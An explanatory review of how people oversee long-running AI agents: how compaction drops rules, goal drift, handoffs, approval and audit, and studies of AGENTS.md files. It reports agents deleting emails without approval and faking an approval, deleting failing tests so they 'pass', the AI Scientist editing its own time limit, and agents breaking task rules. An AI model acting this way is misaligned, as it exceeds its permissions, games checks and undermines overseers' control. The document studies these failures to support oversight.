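# Human Oversight of Long-Running AI Agent Tasks: Maintaining Context and Detecting Drift

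## Long-running agent tasks and the human work they leave

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as file editing, code execution or email to pursue a goal over many steps. A person states the goal, and the agent works out the steps, carries them out and returns a result. Agents now work for hours or days on a single task. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes an agent that spent a few days writing a program to predict the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang, while the researcher checked on it occasionally by phone. Harvard Physics' *Links* lists a particle-physics calculation that took an agent 102 tasks and 270 sessions.

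Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, define oversight as supervising agents so that people can recognise and address their failures. On a task of several days, that work breaks into three jobs: keeping the instructions correct and available, noticing when the agent departs from them, and judging the result. Much of the difficulty comes from the way long runs work mechanically. (A run is one continuous piece of agent work, from the first instruction to the handed-over result.)

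### How a long run works

A language model on its own turns text into more text and keeps nothing between requests. The software around it, called the harness, sends the model the text so far with a description of the available tools, carries out any tool call the model returns, adds the result to the text and sends everything again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes this cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, with dozens of actions in a chain. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) accordingly treats running for days as mostly a harness problem, separate from how well the model reasons. A written instruction therefore influences a step only if the harness includes it in the text for that step.

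That text has a maximum length, the context window, which engineers measure in tokens (words or fragments of words). Anthropic lists a window of a million tokens for many of its recent models. Long runs use a lot of it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report that the average run on two of their test tasks took several hundred thousand tokens, more than many models can hold.

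Most harnesses compact the context window when it is nearly full, usually at 90 to 95% of capacity. The harness has a model summarise the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) points out that compaction covers the whole window, including earlier summaries, so an instruction from the first hour has to survive every later summary. The same guide describes a gentler method, which deletes old tool results that the agent can fetch again and leaves the user's messages unchanged.

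Because the context window is limited, agents keep text outside it. An instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds rules and project facts that an agent reads at the start of each session. Progress notes record what the agent has done. In the project that Mishra-Sharma describes, the instruction file held the overall plan and an accuracy target of 0.1%. A separate changelog held the current status and the failed approaches, so that later sessions would not repeat them. The agent could also edit the instruction file as it worked, which is convenient but lets the agent change the document that is supposed to constrain it.

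A rule written in a file may not reach the model, because coding agents load instruction files in ways few people would guess. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, its coding agent, Codex, reads instruction files once, when it starts. An override file replaces the ordinary file in the same folder, and Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches a limit, 32 kibibytes by default. In Claude Code, the instruction file in the project's top folder survives compaction, but rules that belong to a subfolder do not. Those rules enter the conversation when the agent opens a matching file, and Anthropic warns that compaction then summarises them away with the rest of the conversation.

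Many harnesses also keep a log of the full session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* stresses that this log is separate from the context window. An instruction can therefore be stored in full on a server while the model works without it, unless the harness fetches it back into the context window.

Text can also be lost in handoffs. A new session starts with a fresh window that holds only what the harness loads. An agent can also delegate work to subagents, which in Claude Code normally start with a fresh window too and return only a summary. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a system that investigates security alerts. A "Director" agent poses questions, "Expert" agents gather evidence, and a "Critic" agent reviews their findings. None of them receives the earlier message history. Each gets the Director's journal of decisions, observations and open questions,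 and the Critic's scored review and timeline carry the evidence forward. Slack's engineers chose this design because agents that share too little information produce a disconnected investigation, while agents that share too much tend to confirm what the others already think.

### An invented example: three days of database migration

Suppose a company has agents move its customer database to a new schema (the layout of tables and columns) over three days. On the first morning, an engineer tells them to build the new schema, run the tests before every commit (a saved set of changes to the project's files), and never touch the billing tables. A lead agent divides the work among subagents, and a new session starts each morning.

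| Instruction | Where it is | How the agents could lose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build the new schema | A design document in the project folder, and the partly built schema itself | The engineer changes the design in a meeting and nobody updates the document |
| Run the tests before every commit | The instruction file in the project's top folder | An override file replaces it, the files exceed the size limit, or an agent rewrites the line |
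| Never touch the billing tables | One chat message from the first morning | A summary omits it, a new session starts without it, or the lead agent leaves it out when briefing a subagent |

The schema instruction is hard to lose completely, since any agent can open the design document or inspect the existing tables. The test rule is also fairly safe, although an agent can see it and still ignore it. The billing rule is the easiest to lose because it exists in a single message and obeying it leaves no trace on disk. An untouched table looks the same whether an agent avoided it on purpose or had not reached it yet.

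Salle and colleagues found this pattern in real coding sessions, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone far more often than descriptions of what to build. For this reason, Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in the instruction file. The company in the example could go further and give the agents an account that cannot write to the billing tables, which would protect the tables even if every copy of the rule disappeared.

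### The three jobs

Maintaining shared context means keeping a task's goals, rules, decisions and progress notes correct and accessible to everyone working on it. In the migration, someone has to move the billing rule from the chat to the instruction file and update the design document after the meeting. Most of this work happens before anything goes wrong, and it includes deleting instructions as well as adding them.

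Drift is a growing gap between what an agent does and what people asked it to do, or how they told it to work. Detecting drift means noticing that gap while there is still time to correct it. An agent that starts altering the billing tables on the second afternoon has drifted, and noticing this becomes less useful with every hour that passes.

Quality control means judging the result, which is separate from checking whether the agent followed its instructions. A migration can follow all three instructions and still scramble customers' addresses. An agent can also depart from its instructions and produce an acceptable result. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to average the movement speeds of a group of fruit flies, first for each fly and then across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed was close to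 the group's average, so the answer passed as within tolerance, and checking the output alone would not have revealed the error.

The same laboratory worried about silent defects, which are errors that trigger no warning and pass the visible checks. For example, Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between the two languages can shift every label by one video frame while the code still runs and the graph looks plausible.

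Software can do part of this work. Slack's Critic rated slightly over a quarter of about 170,000 findings below its plausibility threshold, which suggests that a lot of doubtful material can build up during a run before anyone sees a final answer. But the Critic is itself a language model, and Slack acknowledges that the Critic's reviews could give false assurance.

An overseer is the person who notices and corrects an agent's failures, and may not be the person who started the run. An owner is a named person who has the authority to change or stop the workflow and answers for its results. In the migration, the engineer might start the agents, a colleague on call might watch them overnight, and the head of the data team might own the outcome. If the engineer never told the colleague about the billing tables, the colleague could watch attentively all night without noticing a problem with them.

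### Kinds of drift, and changes that only look like it

Constraint loss is drift in which a rule disappears from the text the agent works from. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies side constraints, which are requirements about how to carry out a task that stay in force until the user revises or revokes them or their scope ends. Losing one is hard to see because the goal remains intact. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It complied until its context was compacted. In some sessions, it then responded to a message such as "continue" by deleting emails without approval, while the task seemed from the outside to be going smoothly.

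Goal drift is a larger departure, in which the agent starts pursuing a different goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents run a simulated investment fund for maximum profit while messages pressed them to favour low emissions instead. Most of the models kept to the profit goal, but several of these drifted when they took over partway from a weaker agent that had already drifted. A handoff can therefore pass on drift as well as omit the right goal. Agents may also mistake a means for the end. Osmani describes deleting failing tests to make them "pass" as a very common failure. In the migration, an agent that did this would have been pursuing a clean test report instead of a working database.

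Out-of-date instructions cause problems when they remain in the context after they should have been removed. Users add, replace and withdraw requests during a task, and Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When Users Change Their Minds* that superseded requests keep influencing what agents do. Deleting the old request may not be enough, because plans and conclusions that the agent drew from it can remain. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for cases where the agent acts on stale information even though the current version is in the context window. Unlike a lost instruction, which needs to be restored, a stale one needs to be removed along with whatever the agent built on it.

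A legitimate change of plan can look much like drift to somebody reading a log. Mishra-Sharma's model entry for progress notes describes an agent that tried one method for solving a set of equations, found it unsuitable and switched to another. Passi and Singh describe a less innocent switch by the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Both agents changed course at an obstacle, but the first was free to choose its method, while the time limit was for the experimenters to decide.

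An agent can behave consistently and still pursue the wrong goal. When Menon and colleagues deliberately reversed an agent's goal partway through a task, some models kept following the old one. An overseer therefore cannot identify drift from behaviour alone, and must also know which instructions are currently in force and who was entitled to change them. Errors in this shared context will lead to errors in detecting drift.

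### Approving, interrupting and auditing

People can supervise a run by approving each action, watching and interrupting if needed, or auditing the work afterwards. Passi and Singh count approvals as part of real-time monitoring, and use "steering" to mean the instructions and permissions people set before the agent starts.

Under approval, the harness stops before an action and waits for a person. Claude Code's manual mode asks before file edits and shell commands. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes combining a sandbox, which limits what the agent can touch, with an approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. Approval matters most where nobody can undo the action. Claude Code takes snapshots of files so that users can reverse edits, but Anthropic notes that these do not cover databases, so a snapshot would not bring back the billing tables. The drawback of approval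 is that three days of migration could produce hundreds of requests, and people may slip into approval fatigue, approving requests without reading them. Recent versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user.

One way to supervise an agent is to let it work and interrupt only when something seems wrong. A Claude Code user can stop the agent with a key press, or type a correction that it reads once its current tool calls finish. The supervisor makes far fewer decisions this way but has to notice problems, and people tend to monitor a system less when it usually works (automation complacency). A scrolling log does little to help. Passi and Singh recommend a few well-chosen cues, such as a graph on which the traces of a fly's left and right legs should alternate if the analysis is sound. For the migration,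 a comparable cue would be an alert whenever an agent's account writes to a billing table.

An audit examines the result and the record after the run. It can uncover the fruit-fly shortcut without interrupting anyone, but it comes too late to prevent damage. It can also require a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. An auditor short of time may rely on the agent's own account of its work. This could lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output over other evidence, even when the output is wrong.

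Several kinds of evidence bear on how well people and software do these jobs. Experiments on agents measure how often instructions and goals are lost, histories of real instruction files show who maintains them, and technical tests compare methods for detecting drift. Older theory covers people who monitor reliable machines, and newer experiments study people who check agents' work. Session logs and incident reports show what happens in ordinary use. Company accounts, fieldwork and surveys describe who holds the responsibility now. Laws and standards specify who should hold it, but they don't establish that the person named can do the job.

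## Experiments on agents: how instructions and goals are lost during a run

Researchers have studied two ways an agent can go off course during a long run. In compaction experiments, a rule disappears from the text the agent reads. In goal drift experiments, the agent departs from its goal even though the goal is still in the text. The compaction experiments are newer and use more realistic tasks.

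### How losses compound

When a harness compacts a run, it replaces the text the model was reading with a summary. It keeps working from that summary because, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, working from the full history would mean compacting all of it again at every request. Whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model.

The next compaction starts from that summary. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write the cycle as a simple recursion:

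new summary = C(old summary, new history)

Here C is the model that writes the summary. After the first round, its input no longer includes the user's original message. Suppose the first summary in the database migration omits the ban on touching the billing tables. The ban is then missing from C's input for the second summary, and it returns only if a person repeats it or the harness reloads it from somewhere else.

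Summaries also stay short as the history grows. When Wang and colleagues increased the history in one set of sessions from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the average summary grew only from 672 tokens to 857.

Even a fairly careful summariser will lose rules under these conditions. If each summary independently has a 90% chance of keeping a given rule, the rule has a 35% chance of surviving ten compactions (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

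### Three rules over thirty compactions

Salle and colleagues tested this on long, realistic tasks from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, an agent must reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it must rebuild a program that it can run but whose code it cannot read, and in PostTrainBench, it must train a small language model within ten hours. The researchers used one open-source harness, OpenCode, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens and compared five compaction methods, running each task twice in each setting.

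Compaction did little harm to task scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold. The exception was GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest of the models, which scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. No method beat ordinary summarisation, not even saving the full history to a file that the agent could reread.

The summaries preserved the rules much less reliably than the scores. ProgramBench's opening message forbids the agent to copy the original program, use the internet or submit anything other than an original implementation. The researchers had another model judge whether each summary still stated each rule. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth, 2.41 by the fifteenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth, even though the summary prompt explicitly requested constraints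 that should persist. One researcher also labelled 110 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts. The researcher and the judge mostly agreed. Where they differed, the judge had usually marked missing rules as present, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

The averages hide large differences between models:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
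| Average number of rules missing per summary (of 3) | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.73 |
| Summaries missing at least one rule | 43% | 90% | 99% |
| Summaries missing all three | 0% | 25% | 80% |

These differences also make the rising curve harder to interpret. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times, so the later points on the curve probably come mostly from the GPT models, which dropped more rules from the start. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the changing mix of models rather than losses that compound with each compaction. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Salle and colleagues think newer models may write better summaries, but they could not separate that explanation from differences in how developers train models to continue after a compaction.

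Their explanation for why rules are lost first is that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules, though not correctly.

The same pattern appeared in ordinary use. The researchers extracted 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of feature requirements (what to build), 35.9% of process instructions (how to work) and 36.8% of scope exclusions (what to leave alone). A second judging model from a different company put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, but feature requirements were still lost least often. The sample included only 39 process instructions, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. These sessions came from Claude Code, a different harness, so the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of OpenCode.

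### From a missing rule to a broken one

In their main discussion, Salle and colleagues caution that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so rule loss cannot explain when it starts. Their detailed count supports this for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for the GPT models. Ten of the 12 Claude runs that broke a rule did so before the first compaction, usually in the first 30 or so of roughly 1,400 steps. Only one of the 21 GPT runs broke a rule before its first compaction.

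Most of the GPT runs broke a rule after a summary had dropped it, but this timing would be likely even if the omission had no effect, because the GPT models dropped most rules at almost every compaction. The researchers therefore compared violations after summaries that dropped a rule with violations after summaries that kept it. Agents broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of 1,040 where the summary had kept it (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Violations were more frequent for dropped rules in both comparisons, but either difference could be due to chance.

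Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect in a simulated inbox, which they built after a real email-deletion incident in February 2026. The agent, running on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, was told to sort 460 messages and not delete any until the user approved. The harness compacted the run at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then sent a neutral message such as "Keep going." The agent deleted messages without approval in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. When the scripted user restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13.

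Comparing sessions with and without the restated rule is cleaner than comparing sessions before and after compaction, because both groups continued from the same summaries and mailbox. Sessions before and after compaction also differ in how far the agent had got with the job. The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued in five ways, so the percentages are less precise than they would be from 100 independent sessions.

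Restating the rule helped a lot but did not always work. One agent wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. In one session without the reminder, the task had also changed in the summary from suggesting deletions to making them. An overseer who restates a lost rule should therefore also check how the summary describes the task.

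The most direct evidence that a missing rule causes violations comes from *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026). Chen gave agents a rule, had them do a stretch of routine work, and then made a request that would break the rule. Across seven models and nine tasks, no agent broke the rule while it was still in context. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of sessions. In a check on five of the models, agents never broke the rule when the compaction summary kept it, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary left it out. This check included some sessions with deliberate tampering. Chen then tested one model, GLM-5.1, with and without the rule in the summary. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time when it was missing and never after it was put back.

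Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a spending limit of $100, but by only 6 points for safety norms that models often follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The rules most at risk are therefore the ones that only the organisation could have supplied. The effect also depends on how heavily the harness compresses. When Chen relaxed the summary limit from 15 words to 300, violations fell from 28% to 7%.

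These results are less contradictory than they seem. Chen ended every session with a request that tested the rule, and the inbox agent was already sorting messages for deletion, whereas an agent rebuilding a program might work for hours without any reason to go online. The risk depends on how often a rule disappears and how often the agent has occasion to break it. In the database migration, that occasion could come up many times a day.

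Agents can also comply with a rule they no longer have, perhaps because the sensible action happens to satisfy it. Wang and colleagues tested constraints from real software issues with a compression method that kept fewer than 1% of them. The model still chose the compliant answer about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting missing rules therefore overstates how many are broken, though missing rules are easier to count. None of these experiments measures the harm to real users.

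### What helps a rule survive

Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark that inserts 15 constraints, such as an instruction to draft emails but let the user send them, into long conversations and checks which constraints remain in the summary. The methods they tested kept 17% on average. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints from real software issues.

This is far below the 81% in real coding sessions, probably in part because the benchmark mostly used smaller open-weight models. Its results also varied widely. With the same summary prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of constraints in research sessions and under 7% in chat sessions. The researchers had built each chat session from many separate conversations, so an early instruction could easily look irrelevant by the end. The 17% figure is therefore a poor guide to how a current commercial agent would perform.

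A constraint's position in the conversation affected retention most. In tool-use sessions, one summariser kept 36% of constraints from the start of the conversation, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end, so rules set at the start of a run are the most likely to be lost. Calling a constraint important raised retention from 24% to 38% with the same summariser. Stating that it applied for the rest of the session worked nearly as well, but doing both added almost nothing. Retention rose quickly as a constraint was repeated up to about ten times, and the benefit levelled off by around thirty.

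Changing the summary prompt also helped, though not enough. When the researchers told two summarisers to preserve every lasting constraint, retention in chat sessions rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for one and from 3.3% to 37.6% for the other.

Keeping the rules out of the summary worked much better. In this design, a small model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting constraint into a separate list, which the harness attaches after every compaction. The list included 90 to 95% of the constraints, and agents that received it complied 93 to 96% of the time. The same researchers wrote the constraints and designed the software that looked for them, so messier instructions would probably give lower figures.

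Chen found a similar benefit from placing the rule in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the harness did not summarize. Compaction caused no extra violations in that case, but violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction and by 45 points when it was an entry in the agent's memory.

The choice of summariser can matter more than the choice of agent. Chen had three models write summaries for one another. Agents working from GLM-5.1's summaries broke the rule in 7 to 13% of sessions, whichever model was acting. With summaries from DeepSeek or Claude, the range was 33 to 93%. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 53% of the time when it worked from a DeepSeek summary. Each combination had only 15 sessions, but the gap is large. If a team tests its agent carefully and then has a cheaper model write the summaries, its tests won't show how often those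 summaries lose the rules.

### Losing the place

Compaction can disrupt a run even when the agent can look up every fact again. Min and colleagues studied this in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications. At 590 compaction points, they restored the same state and let the agent continue either from the raw recent history or from the summary. Agents that continued from the summary had about 11 more blocked or failed actions per 100 at the first step and repeated more of their earlier tool calls.

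Agents working from a summary were also worse at recognising that they had finished. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, they ended the task when they should have in 45% of samples, against 67% for agents with the full history. Deleting the oldest messages did better than either, at 77%. Min and colleagues suggest that keeping the latest exchanges word for word helps the agent track where it is in the task. The tests used one model throughout and limits far smaller than a real context window, so the numbers won't carry over directly. An agent that starts redoing finished work may have just been through a compaction.

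### Leaving a goal that is still in view

Lost text does not explain every failure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered, and these breakdowns were not clearly linked to the context window filling up.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal. In one example, an agent identifies the actress it needs in its first search, then runs three more searches about the same film. In another, a checking agent keeps rejecting acceptable answers because its job is to accept only answers beyond doubt. Each step looks reasonable on its own, so this kind of drift is hard to see in a log.

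Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, developed the simulated investment fund that later studies reused. The agent's goal was either profit or low emissions, and it received news and emails that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal but did not order a change. The drift score measures how far the share of the budget invested according to the goal falls compared with an undisturbed run. If that share drops from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

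All four models drifted to some degree, although stating the goal more forcefully reduced the drift considerably. Agents had more trouble when they had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions, and they drifted more the longer the temporary phase lasted. They were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, held its goal almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of the temporary phase.

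To test whether the length of the text caused the drift, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they filled the record with examples of the agent giving nonsense replies, the agents increasingly failed to return to their task. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. The researchers called the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. They also advised against using the test to compare future models because it was already too easy for the best model.

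Newer models hold their goals better. When Menon and colleagues repeated the test with models from 2025, all stayed at or near zero drift for 30 rounds of pressure, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. But *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents broke their standing instructions increasingly often when someone pressed them to do so for the sake of a value such as privacy or security. Agents may be especially easy to talk out of an instruction when breaking it sounds responsible.

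The most recent evidence is more reassuring about goals. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) had four agents, including ones running GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, build browser games from scratch, in runs that averaged about 1,000 model calls. In the development logs, the agents rarely lost track of the goal. This was a favourable test, because each agent had a written specification and made a plan before it started, and the setup included no pressure to change course. Still, together with the compaction results, it suggests that a current agent is more likely to lose a rule about how to work than to abandon the task.

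### A lost intention and a lost link

An agent can also keep its goal and apply it to the wrong thing. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) separates two failures usually grouped under the term "goal drift". In commitment drift, the intention is missing from the later context. In binding drift, the intention and the object are both present, but the agent loses the connection between them.

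An agent that has forgotten the rule never to touch the billing tables has commitment drift. If it remembers the rule but no longer connects "billing" with a table called "accounts_v2", it has binding drift. Repeating the rule would help in the first case but not in the second, where the agent needs a list of the tables that the rule covers.

Arjmandi's experiment supports only part of this distinction. Agents played a puzzle game while ordinary code fed them a plan stored outside the model. They never abandoned the plan when the plan store was on, and abandoned it at every step that counted when the store was off. But the software scored the agents without the store against a plan it had worked out in the background and never shown them, so a high abandonment score was hard to avoid. The test covered one game with three runs per setting, one of which gave no usable score. No agent completed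 a level in the wider set of 52 runs. Binding drift could not appear, because code handled the aiming instead of the model. The distinction is useful for deciding how to repair a run, but the numbers are not reliable.

### What this means for handoffs

The experiments on inherited drift show why a handoff needs more care than passing on the record. Menon and colleagues took a 30-round run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its profit goal and had newer models continue it for ten rounds. Although the instructions still stated the right goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had held the goal on their own, took up the weaker agent's drift. Models that reason at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently.

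Some agents had the right goal but acted on only part of it. In the version with a temporary phase, most models invested new money in the right shares after taking over but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Similarly, a new agent on the database migration might write correct code but leave its predecessor's mistakes in place. The handoff should therefore include an instruction to check the existing work as well as continue it.

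Clearer wording helped in some cases. GPT-5-mini did poorly until its instructions said explicitly that it could use the whole budget, including existing holdings. A simple test of obedience was less useful for predicting drift. Qwen3-235B usually followed its standing instructions when a user message directly contradicted them, but it was among the models most likely to inherit drift.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The pressure tests all used the record of a single drifting run, and the agents had only two opposing goals to choose between. When Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simulated emergency room, where agents decided the order of patients in a queue, most models recovered after taking over. They suspect that recovery was easier because the task was simpler.

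Giving a new agent the previous agent's full record can pass on bad habits, but a summary can leave out rules the previous agent was given. The safest approach these experiments suggest is to take the goal and the rules from the original instructions, with any changes the user has since made, and to use the previous agent's record only as evidence of what it did. For the migration, the new agent would get the current design, the ban on touching the billing tables (with each table named), and an instruction to compare the half-built database with both before changing anything.

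## Studies of shared instruction files: who edits them, whether they help, how they go out of date

Teams move lasting rules from chat into an instruction file because the harness reloads the file each session, so the rules can survive compaction. But the harness also reloads outdated lines, so someone has to keep the file accurate. Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that one wrong line causes the same mistake in every task, for every agent and team member, until someone corrects it.

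### What the files contain

In October 2026, Zarzycki checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects for *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026). Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the top folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. On average, about half of the statements were rules, 30% described the project, and the rest were references, such as commands and pointers to other documents.

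Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 projects and sorted a sample of 332 by hand. Of the sample, 75.9% covered testing, 70.8% how to write the code and 68.1% the structure of the system, but only 14.8% covered security and 14.5% performance. A standard readability formula rated the typical file as difficult or fairly difficult, but its scores barely matched a human reader's judgement.

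In Zarzycki's census, 74% of the instructions came without a reason. If a file bans changes to the billing tables and doesn't explain why, a later maintainer can't tell whether the ban was meant for one migration or for good, so the safe choice is to leave it in.

### How often people edit them

In the projects that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied, developers had changed 59 to 67% of the files more than once, depending on the tool. Edits typically came one to three days apart. The researchers take this spacing as a sign that developers add rules as new needs come up, since someone debugging a prompt would make many edits within an hour. The files tend to grow. In a sample of 100 later edits, 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones and at most 19 removed any.

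Zarzycki found even more upkeep, with 81.8% of projects editing their instructions after creating them. Companies seem to update theirs much less. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined 441 private code repositories (project folders with a full edit history) at 27 companies. Developers had never changed 73.8% of the AI configuration files after adding them.

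Differences between these samples could explain the gap. Zarzycki selected popular projects with recent activity. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also counted settings files and reusable commands, which may need fewer edits, and their data ended in February 2026. The figures vary even among open-source projects. According to Zarzycki, *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) reports that half of the AGENTS.md files in its sample had never changed. The company sample is probably the better guide to a company's own files.

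### Who makes the edits

The best evidence on authorship comes from marks that coding agents leave in the edit history, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. Zarzycki found such marks on 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that touched instruction files. An agent-marked commit created the instructions in 17.7% of projects, and a later agent-marked commit edited them in 36.4% of projects.

These figures are probably too low, because many tools leave no mark and some projects forbid them. They don't show which words the agent wrote, or whether a person dictated them. Some text comes from outside the project. In 44 projects, the development server of Next.js, a web framework, had inserted its own block of instructions.

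Usually only a few people work on a project's AI files. In the company repositories, the average was 1.0 to 1.5 people in projects that had at most basic rules and settings, and 3.4 in projects that also had reusable agents, commands or guides.

None of these researchers report the editors' jobs or whether a second person reviewed the changes, so it is unknown how often the person who edits the file also runs the agents or is responsible for the result.

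Evidence on why people edit these files is limited. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners by Cai and colleagues. Respondents said they changed rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, usually by adding a new prohibition. This works only for errors that somebody notices.

### Whether the files raise success rates

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran the largest experiment described here. They built 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files, and added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard test set from popular projects without such files. Four agents attempted each task without a file and with an agent-generated one. The agents also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own file.

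The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 20% and 23% respectively. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), so having an agent write the file doesn't seem worth the added cost.

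The agents did follow the instructions. When the file mentioned uv, a Python package tool, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost. Many of the instruction files contained overviews of the project's folders, but these did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, varied how the instructions reached the agent. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, all from three Python projects, with three attempts per task in each condition:

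| Instructions supplied | Claude Code: tasks passed | Codex: tasks passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The whole file, placed in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic pages to look up when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences are small and inconsistent, and the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculates that it would have missed a true difference of 30 percentage points 43% of the time, and that detecting a difference of 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks. The results support those of the larger experiment but would not be convincing on their own.

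In one of the near misses Khatri examined, an agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent identified the rule it had to enforce but wired up the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that these agents lacked engineering skill, which the instruction file could not supply.

The file may still have saved time. One project's file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the whole file and 1.67 times with the topic pages. These averages come from only a handful of tasks, and Khatri had not planned the comparison in advance.

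Evidence on code quality is more favourable but comes from a weaker study design. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared open-source projects before and after they adopted coding agents as their first AI tool. Code complexity, meaning how hard the code is to follow, rose by 53% in projects without AI configuration files and by 27% in projects with them. The margins of error overlap, and some projects may have added the files only after adopting agents. Teams that write instructions may also be more careful in general. The researchers offer the result as a hypothesis.

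### Why a file can matter without raising success rates

These experiments mostly measured whether the code did what the task description asked. Gloaguen and colleagues designed their new tests to accept any implementation that solved the task, so an agent could pass while ignoring a project's conventions and gained nothing by following them.

Suppose the database migration consists of 100 small tasks, and two of them give the agent a reason to alter the billing tables. An instruction file that bans such changes could prevent both violations. This would matter a great deal to the company, but it wouldn't change the pass rate, because no test covers those tables.

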